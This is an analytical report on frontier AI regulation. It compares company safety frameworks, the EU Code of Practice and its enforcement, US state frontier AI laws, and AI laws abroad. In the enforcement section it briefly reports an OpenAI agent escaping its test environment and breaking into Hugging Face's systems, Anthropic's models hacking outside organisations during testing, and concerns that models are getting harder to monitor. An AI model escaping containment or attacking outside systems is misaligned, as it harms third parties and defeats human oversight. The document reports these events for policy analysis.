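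Chinese open models also limit what the United States can achieve by restricting its own companies. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration code as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its test covered only the reported technique, not the much stronger abilities of Mythos 5. For that technique, though, the order took away an American product while a Chinese one remained in use.

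Governments have a little more control over open models through the platforms that distribute them. According to CEPS, most open models come from American and Chinese developers and pass through GitHub and Hugging Face, two hosting sites based in the United States. An American order could make those sites remove a file or refuse downloads from certain countries. European governments have less influence over the sites, and no government can recall copies already downloaded.

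## Company safety frameworks, the EU Code of Practice and worldwide application

Frontier AI developers published safety frameworks before any law required them, and the EU's 2025 Code of Practice repeats much of what companies had already promised. The Code may therefore have had no influence on a framework published after it.

### Promises before the Code

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic modeled the policy's graded levels on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model had reached the next level, Anthropic would release it only with stronger safeguards. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

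Days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Britain and South Korea held a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No regulator could enforce these promises. *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals. It counts 20 signatories to the Seoul text and ranks it as one of the two lightest.

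Meta and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published their first frameworks in time for the Paris summit, though xAI's was a draft. Several other signatories had published nothing by then.

### What the Code's safety chapter requires

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several US state laws. Twelve developers have probably exceeded the EU threshold, seven of them American and one European, according to *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026).

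Independent experts wrote the Code to explain how a developer can meet these duties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. One of the vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, co-author of the 2022 paper on the Brussels effect and AI. Only the chapter on safety and security concerns the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the procedure:

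1. The developer writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.
2. Before release, it assesses each model for four named risks and any others it identifies. The named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.
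3. It tests the model with the best available methods. Unless the model is similar to one already found safe, it also gives independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.
4. It compares the results with risk tiers it has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
5. It proceeds only if the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, and if necessary keeps the model off the market or recalls it.
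6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, and updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

Signatories must also protect model weights from theft. They must plan for attackers at least as capable as a team of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The security duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download, so strong open-weight releases reduce the number of closed models that need this protection.

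A signatory that learns its model contributed to a serious incident must send a first report within two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

The Code sets out a detailed procedure, but each company writes its own risk tiers and decides what counts as acceptable. Crum finds the AI Act itself very procedural, which is one reason he doubts it will work like earlier EU product rules. A limit on lead in solder is the same for every manufacturer, whereas two developers can follow the Code's steps and reach different decisions about similar models.

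The Code also brings company practice back into regulation by defining "best practice" as whatever developers of these models accept as best at a given time. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a template from a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on what existing company policies have in common, so a developer that adopts it copies both the EU and its competitors.

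### Who signed and who refused

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. No Chinese developer had signed.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that decline to sign give up the legal certainty the Code offers, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains, and xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

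Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews (2025). Meta still had to comply with the AI Act, and developers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta also kept its own safety framework and had released a new version four days before its refusal. A large developer can evidently maintain a framework without signing the Code, so the existence of a framework is poor evidence of the Code's influence.

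### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only engage with companies informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, request access to models, evaluate them itself and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Next Web reported that the enforcement unit had 36 people, and Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

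A fine based on worldwide turnover can exceed what a company earns from AI in Europe. Nagrath gives Microsoft's 2025 revenue as $281.7 billion and its projected annual AI revenue as $13 billion. A fine of 3% of total revenue would be about $8.5 billion, roughly two-thirds of the AI revenue. Such fines give diversified companies a strong reason to comply if they stay in Europe.

In July 2026, before the new powers took effect, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside organisations during testing.

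Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission sent its first formal requests in August, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the recipients. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

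By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Commission had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. The Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

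Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing, because the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a developer places on the EU market, and a model in a laboratory may not be on any market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question. The Code is clearer because signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to report cyberattacks involving their models. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, so they may have promised more than the law itself requires.

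If the questions lead OpenAI to secure its test environments better, people everywhere will benefit, because its agents can attack a company in Ohio as easily as one in Paris. That worldwide benefit would still result from extraterritorial reach, as with a global merger, because the regulated conduct happens once and has no separate European version.

### Which duties have effects outside Europe

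CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the safety chapter might show which norms would shape global expectations for frontier AI. It does so more for some duties than for others.

| Duty in the Code | Where the developer carries it out | Effect outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model for the four named risks | Once, on weights that customers share worldwide | The same tests cover what people elsewhere use |
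| Protect the weights from theft | Wherever the developer stores them | The same protection |
| Make a senior manager who does not run research or products responsible for monitoring risk | Head office | The same manager |
| Withhold or recall a model with unacceptable risks | Possibly only in the EU | None, if the developer keeps selling elsewhere |
| Report on models and incidents | Brussels | None, unless someone publishes the report |

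Testing is a fixed cost, and developers would save nothing by selling an untested version outside Europe, because the model's weights are the same. They therefore have no reason to confine the first three duties to Europe.

Withholding a model is easier to limit to Europe. In the AI Act, "the market" means the EU market, and the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact there. A developer that found a model too risky under the Code could keep it out of Europe and sell it in America, much as Meta withheld its multimodal models from Europeans. The Code's stop rule covers development as well as sale, but the Commission can order a recall only in the EU.

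Reports to Brussels can still inform people elsewhere. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. They also agree that, in most cases, they will not delay publishing independent evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. An American regulator may therefore learn of a danger from a test that the Code made possible.

The AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A general-purpose model also sold to the public remains covered, but the exclusion probably applies to special versions such as those Anthropic built for US national security agencies. The Code also lets signatories redact their model reports where national security law requires it, so an American secrecy rule could keep a model's test results on nuclear weapons, for example, from the AI Office.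 Europe's strictest rules therefore have the least effect on governments' military and security uses, which may be the most dangerous.

### Frameworks before and after the Code

A change in practice should appear as a new test, threshold or restriction, whereas relabelling would only add a citation to existing practice. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, compared the companies' frameworks with the Code in November 2025 and listed the version of each then in force. Its list and the developers' own documents allow a rough comparison.

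| Developer | Last version before the Code | What followed | Likely effect of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Version 2, February 2025 | Version 3, September 2025, added harmful manipulation | Possibly a changed practice |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | The same version in November 2025 | None visible in the public framework |
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, May 2025 | A separate compliance document, December 2025; version 3, February 2026 | Legal duties kept apart from voluntary ones |
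| xAI | Draft, February 2025 | Finished version, August 2025; versions citing laws, December 2025 and June 2026 | Probably faster publication, then relabelling |

All four developers' safety frameworks define thresholds by what a model can do, regardless of where its users live. Any change the EU brings about in these frameworks therefore applies worldwide, at least as written.

Google DeepMind is the best candidate for a company that made a real change because of the Code. About ten weeks after the Code named harmful manipulation as one of its four risks, the company added a threshold with the same name. But it had studied manipulation for years and described the threshold as building on that research, so it may have planned to add it anyway.

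OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction. Its framework tracked persuasion as a dangerous ability from 2023 until April 2025, when the company removed the category and left the subject to its usage rules. OpenAI then signed the Code, which requires an assessment of harmful manipulation. The April framework was still in force in November 2025, so any such assessment for the EU took place outside the document that governs OpenAI's releases worldwide.

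In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's new frontier AI law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Two months later it dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little while its rivals carried on. The stop rule in the EU Code of Practice did not change, so a promise Anthropic had once made to everyone is now mainly a European commitment, though Anthropic still judges for itself which risks are acceptable.

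xAI offers the best timing evidence. It had promised to finish its draft framework within three months and missed that deadline. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report. The AI Act's duties began on 2 August, and on 20 August xAI published both the finished framework and a report on Grok 4. Outside researchers had criticised the company's silence in the meantime, so the law was not the only pressure, but voluntary promises alone had not been enough.

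The later versions look more like relabelling. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, states that it complies with California's law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), published in June, credits terminology to the EU Code in a footnote. It sorts model behaviour into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities, but xAI had already used these categories in its August 2025 report on Grok 4.

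These comparisons cover only documents. A company can improve its tests without revising its framework, or revise its framework without changing its tests. Uuk summarises a related complaint from a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU cannot yet check claims about evaluation results or computing power.

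### Almost 3,000 companies and the AI Act

*Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, and the Foundation's related analysis of the AI Act cover companies beyond the frontier developers. The Foundation collected public information on how 2,973 companies govern AI. It found that 47% of those citing the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU, which it called a "Brussels Effect" that is "not yet broad-based".

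The percentages build on one another, as figures in Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, show. The company counts below are calculated from them:

- 13% of all companies have a formal framework for governing AI, or about 386.
- 53% of those cite the AI Act, or about 205.
- 47% of those have their headquarters outside the EU, or about 96.

The headline figure is therefore based on about 3% of the companies. In this group, 35% (about 34 companies) are American and nearly 40% are information technology firms.

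Hajdari's article opens with the claim that these firms have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but having a foreign headquarters does not by itself exempt them. The same article notes the Act's extraterritorial reach, and the Foundation found that American interest came largely from technology and healthcare companies with a significant European market. Many of them were probably preparing to comply with a law that binds them, which is not diffusion. The Foundation's examples have the same problem, since it says Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI aligned themselves with the Code to keep access to the European market.

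Companies can also cite the Act without acting on it. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% of the companies in the data conduct no AI impact assessments, and only 12.4% have a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions. Non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on planning and board oversight, but this may be because companies that write detailed disclosures are better organised. Some of the Act's duties had also not yet begun. For example, the requirement that certain users of high-risk AI assess its effects on fundamental rights will apply only from December 2027.

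*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times based on the same data, argues that the real test is whether people can challenge harmful decisions, not whether companies mention the Act. A narrower test, of global product design, would compare a company's treatment of job applicants before and after it began citing the Act, looking at applicants in places like Ohio or Tokyo whom the Act does not protect. The Foundation's data do not allow this comparison, because they record disclosures for each company as a whole.

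### Chinese developers

Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers before release, protect data and be more open about their models. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to stop development at a defined threshold.

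The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison listed a safety framework for each of the five American developers but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai had not published one, although it had signed an international promise to do so. A more detailed Chinese text is the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed in July 2025. It includes warning thresholds and red lines for frontier models but doesn't bind companies.

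The AI Act applies to Chinese developers that offer models in the EU, and Fortune names DeepSeek among the companies the AI Office will monitor. But these developers have little incentive to comply. Nagrath puts Chinese chatbots' share of European chatbot traffic at 0.03%, so a Chinese company that faced an expensive demand from the EU could leave the market and lose almost nothing.

Nothing in this record suggests that the Code has changed Chinese practice. Chinese companies' 2024 promises came before the Code, and China's industry body and government are more likely than the Code to influence how the companies carry them out.

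### The White House accord

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, but its government became more involved in 2026. After Anthropic gave a restricted group access to its Mythos model in April, the White House considered requiring a review before companies release their most capable models. According to CSIS, the executive order it issued in June created only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, already had pre-release testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and made new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

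On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's November 2026 note *What's In A Name?*. A Reuters report of December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gave the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

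The accord overlaps with the Code, whose signatories already assign responsibility for risk to senior managers. The accord may go further on outside checks. The Code calls for external assurance only "as appropriate", and its independent evaluators test models, whereas an auditor usually checks whether a company follows its own procedures.

The overlap doesn't show that Washington copied Brussels. Several of the companies had safety teams before either text existed, and auditing is an old remedy for weak internal controls. The accord also involved some pressure, since the June order against Anthropic had given other developers reason to cooperate.

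A safety team in California works on the same model that Europeans use, so an American promise can affect European customers, and the Code can affect Americans. The accord's effects on Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI will be hard to separate from the effects of the duties they accepted in the Code. Meta and Nvidia did not sign the Code, so a new safety team or audit at either company in early 2027 would be easier to attribute to the accord.

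## Frontier AI laws copied between US states and between countries

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, and large parts of the three texts are the same. The laws require the safety frameworks that developers had been publishing voluntarily. Governments outside the United States have mostly borrowed from the EU's AI Act instead, and have taken much less of it.

### California's second attempt

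In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies that rent out computing clusters to check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

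Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts, who emphasised transparency when they published it in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, concentrated on disclosure, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places its heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million:

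1. A large developer publishes a framework that explains its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its security and its use of outside evaluators.
2. Every frontier developer publishes a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large developers add a summary of their risk assessments.
3. A large developer also sends the state a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
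4. Every frontier developer reports a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The law lets developers decide how much risk to accept.

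Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York adopted much of it within six months.

### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, by the law firm Cooley, describes the new definition of a frontier model as "lifted nearly verbatim" from California's. New York also adopted California's definitions of catastrophic risk and of a large developer, and the name "frontier AI framework".

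Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, as first signed | New York, as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, or trained on the output of such a model | Same as California | Same as California |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $5 million spent on one model and $100 million on all | Same as California | Same as California |
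| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Outside audit | None | Every year | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Ban on unsafe release | None | Yes | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
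| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Start | January 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

In all three states, the attorney general enforces the penalties. Private citizens who think a developer has broken its own framework can complain to the state but cannot sue under these laws.

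When New York copied California's law, it dropped its yearly audit, its whistleblower protection and its ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it cut its maximum penalties by 90%. It also added requirements for model reports and regular summaries of internal risks, and it lowered the threshold for harm, which the original act had set at 100 people.

The strict version would probably not have lasted anyway, because Hochul had made amendment a condition of signing and, CSIS reports, the industry fiercely opposed outside evaluation. California's text was a finished compromise that another governor had accepted and developers were already preparing to follow. Without it, New York legislators would have had to negotiate their own compromise, and they might have kept a limited audit or a narrower release ban. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which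 the final version of SB 53 became the benchmark and other bills quickly moved towards it.

### Illinois and the deleted audit

Illinois borrowed from both California and New York. Large developers must report incidents within 72 hours, file an ownership statement and pay fees towards the regulator's costs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, a summary of the final text. New York has these rules, but California does not. (CSIS gives the Illinois deadline as 15 days, but the law firm's summary is more detailed.) Like California but unlike New York, Illinois also protects whistleblowers and stops its cities from writing their own AI rules.

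The audit duty came from neither law's final version. Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent third-party auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), a duty that closely resembles the one New York deleted in March. Michigan's pending bill uses spending thresholds of $5 million and $100 million, much like those New York abandoned. A provision dropped in one state can evidently reappear in another, though these similarities don't prove that the drafters worked from New York's old text, because audit proposals were circulating in several states.

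The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law, including the developer's own published framework. A company with a weak framework can still pass. The law does set standards for auditors' competence and independence and requires developers to publish a report.

The effect of Illinois's audit requirement will be hard to isolate because six large companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois requires it. But the companies can drop their voluntary audits, while the Illinois requirement would last until the legislature repealed it or Congress overrode it.

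### Where the template came from

The CSIS comparison covers six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the 2024 Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine texts require or promise a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and publication of the framework in some form. Leading developers were already doing most of this. Provisions that went well beyond company practice fared worse:

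| Provision | American bills that contained it | Outcome by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | All six | Law in three states |
| Compulsory outside audit or evaluation | SB 1047, SB 53 for part of the summer of 2025, RAISE, Illinois, Michigan | Law in Illinois, pending in Michigan, vetoed with SB 1047, deleted from SB 53 and RAISE |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too risky | SB 1047, RAISE | Vetoed with SB 1047, deleted from RAISE |
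| Ability to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 | Vetoed, and absent from the newer bills |
| Duties for companies that supply computing power | SB 1047 | Vetoed |

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already promised to hold back the models covered by the release ban, but no American state now requires them to do so. CSIS attributes the loss of such provisions to industry opposition and a concern that they were too prescriptive. A company that makes the promise voluntarily can decide when it applies and can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause training.

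Anthropic published its Frontier Model Transparency Framework while legislators were debating the main state bills, and intended it for state, federal or international lawmakers. Like SB 53, the framework covered only the largest developers and relied on disclosure. SB 53 is somewhat stricter because it also requires security measures, which CSIS could not find in Anthropic's text.

Despite this overlap, the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 names three advocacy groups, not Anthropic, as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Groups like these work in several states at once, so similar wording in two laws may come from shared advisers, as with model bills.

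CSIS explains the convergence this way and rejects the idea that the EU exported its rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the Code and co-wrote Newsom's expert report. The same few developers commented on every text. The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, while the EU chose 10^25.

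The threshold is good evidence that the states did not copy the AI Act's definitions. The shared advisers are weaker evidence against European influence, because they can bring European ideas to Sacramento as easily as American ideas to Brussels.

The claim that only moderate bills succeed also has limits. It rests on six bills, two of which were still pending when CSIS wrote. Legislators in California and New York voted for strict versions, which their governors then stopped or softened. In Illinois, the legislature and the governor both kept the audit requirement.

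### Three laws for the same companies

The copies of SB 53 cover almost no new firms, because a developer with a frontier model and $500 million in revenue almost certainly serves customers in all three states and already had to comply in California. South Korea's copy of the EU's chemicals rules, by contrast, covered Korean firms that had never sold anything in Europe.

There are few such developers. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen more between that figure and the EU's threshold. Developers rarely publish their computing figures, so the true numbers are probably higher.

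New York and Illinois therefore add mostly details. New York's regulator can write further rules, which California's cannot, and it will learn of ordinary incidents within three days, compared with fifteen in California. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws have in effect created a national standard. This is true for published documents, because a developer writes one framework that people in every state can read, but reports on incidents and internal risks go only to the states that require them.

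The copies also serve as insurance. If California repealed SB 53, developers would still owe New York and Illinois a framework.

### Five countries outside the EU

The EU's AI Act has two main parts that other governments could copy. One sorts AI systems by use, bans a few uses and requires extensive checks for "high-risk" ones such as hiring. The other covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable.

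South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Its rules on "high-impact" systems resemble the EU's rules on high-risk systems, and it requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. But CEPA points out that the law omits the EU's bans and its compulsory inspections before launch. Developers review their own risks, and outside certification is optional. The law also requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks and monitor for accidents. The government set the threshold for these duties at 10^26 operations, the same number used in the US. Korea seems to have taken its approach to regulating uses from Europe and its definition of frontier models from the US, which fits Crum's picture of governments borrowing selectively from several leaders.

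Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 whose main purpose is to promote the technology. The government can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, but it cannot fine them. The law has no list of high-risk uses and no special duties for frontier models, so little of it comes from the EU's AI Act.

Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025 and in force since March 2026, is closer to the European approach. It sorts systems by risk, prohibits certain practices and requires checks on high-risk systems before people use them. Because most of its duties depend on how a system is used, it affects a frontier model mainly when a company builds that model into a regulated system.

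Brazil's Senate approved a bill in December 2024 that bans some uses of AI and regulates others as high-risk. It also sets duties for general-purpose systems that pose a "systemic risk", a term the EU also uses. CEPA reports that industry pressure had already weakened the high-risk provisions. The lower house had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

Canada started early, introducing a bill on "high-impact" AI systems in June 2022. The government later proposed adding duties for general-purpose AI. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and the government that took office that spring chose not to revive it in full.

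| | Similar to the EU's rules on uses? | Duties for frontier models? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Partly | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Ministry of Science and ICT, with fines up to 30 million won |
| Japan | No | No | The government can investigate and advise, but not fine |
| Vietnam | Largely | Mainly through regulated uses | Government agencies led by the Ministry of Science and Technology |
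| Brazil (bill) | Largely | Yes, for systemic risk | The data protection authority would coordinate other regulators |
| Canada (lapsed bill) | Partly | Proposed as an amendment | Nobody |

The maximum penalties differ widely. The European Commission could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, or 3% of revenue, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. New York could seek up to $3 million for a repeated violation, and California up to $1 million. South Korea's maximum is worth about €21,000, according to CEPA, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. A developer that obeys the Korean law probably does so to protect its reputation and its relations with the ministry.

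### How the 2022 forecast has held up

Siegmann and Anderljung judged in 2022 that other countries were likely to copy at least parts of the EU's AI rules. CEPA's survey, which describes the situation in about 2025, found few countries doing so. It named Peru, which has two AI laws that follow the European approach, and the bills in Canada and Brazil. Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Switzerland had chosen lighter rules. Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, but this is weak evidence of the Act's appeal because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and routinely adopts EU market law.

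CEPA cites several explanations from legal scholars. The Act combines product safety checks, tests for effects on fundamental rights and voluntary codes, which makes it hard to copy. The EU also legislated before international bodies had agreed on an approach. Many governments expect AI to do more good than harm and are reluctant to make start-ups pay for audits and paperwork before they sell anything.

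Since the survey, Canada's bill has died and Vietnam has passed a law that resembles the EU's. The survey's comparison with data protection is also a little unfair, because the EU adopted its first data protection directive in 1995 and the copies accumulated over decades. Still, the forecast was right only in a limited sense. Several governments have adopted the EU's idea of sorting AI by risk and some of its vocabulary, but few have adopted the expensive checks before a product reaches the market, which are the part most likely to change what developers do.

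Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expected the Act to spread and thought its success could harm the EU's own aims. They argue as follows:

1. The EU built the AI Act on its product safety law, largely because its treaties give it broad power to regulate the single market and no general power to legislate on fundamental rights.
2. Product safety law treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works for a faulty machine, but some violations of rights have no obvious number, and many small intrusions can add up to a serious one.
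3. The Act's requirements are abstract, so developers and private standards bodies decide what they mean in practice.
4. Countries that copy the Act copy these weaknesses, and the EU may then struggle to correct them by treaty because the weaker model has become the international norm.

The last step depends on many countries copying the law, which has not happened, so the EU has mostly had neither the influence nor the side effect. Countries that copy a law can also fix weaknesses in it. Brazil's bill gives people affected by AI decisions rights, including rights to an explanation and to contest the result. The argument does apply to copied vocabulary. A government can advertise a "risk-based" law modelled on Europe's while leaving out the checks, and its citizens may think they have more protection than they do.

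### The EU postpones its own rules

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The European Parliament and the member states agreed to it in 2026. The duties will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

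South Korea's and Vietnam's laws therefore took effect before the European rules they partly resemble, and the European delay did not suspend either of them. This matches the prediction that a copied law survives when the original weakens. The two governments cannot have copied because they had learned from the results of the EU's high-risk rules, since there were none. They may have been following a respected example, competing to look like a safe place for AI investment, or simply looking for a draft to work from.

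The delay gives undecided governments a reason to wait. If they wait, the EU will have slowed the copying it hoped for.

### Federal moves to override the states

Congress can override state AI laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on them and dropped the idea. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding to states with "onerous" ones. The president can't cancel a state law by himself, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under the proposal, states would keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting children and consumers.

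In early June, two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the ban could cover all three frontier laws. A fact sheet from Trahan's office also listed California's law on training data summaries and part of its law on labelling AI-generated images. The draft's own rules for frontier developers followed the same pattern as the states', so Congress would have copied the state laws while displacing them.

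OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, made a similar request the same week, proposing a federal framework based on recent and pending state laws, which it called "reverse federalism" (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This fits the sequence that Siegmann and Anderljung predicted for American companies, although the rule OpenAI wanted to spread came from the states rather than Europe.

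More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the override. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it unless its authors narrowed the override and strengthened federal powers. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its co-sponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, describes three levels of duty:

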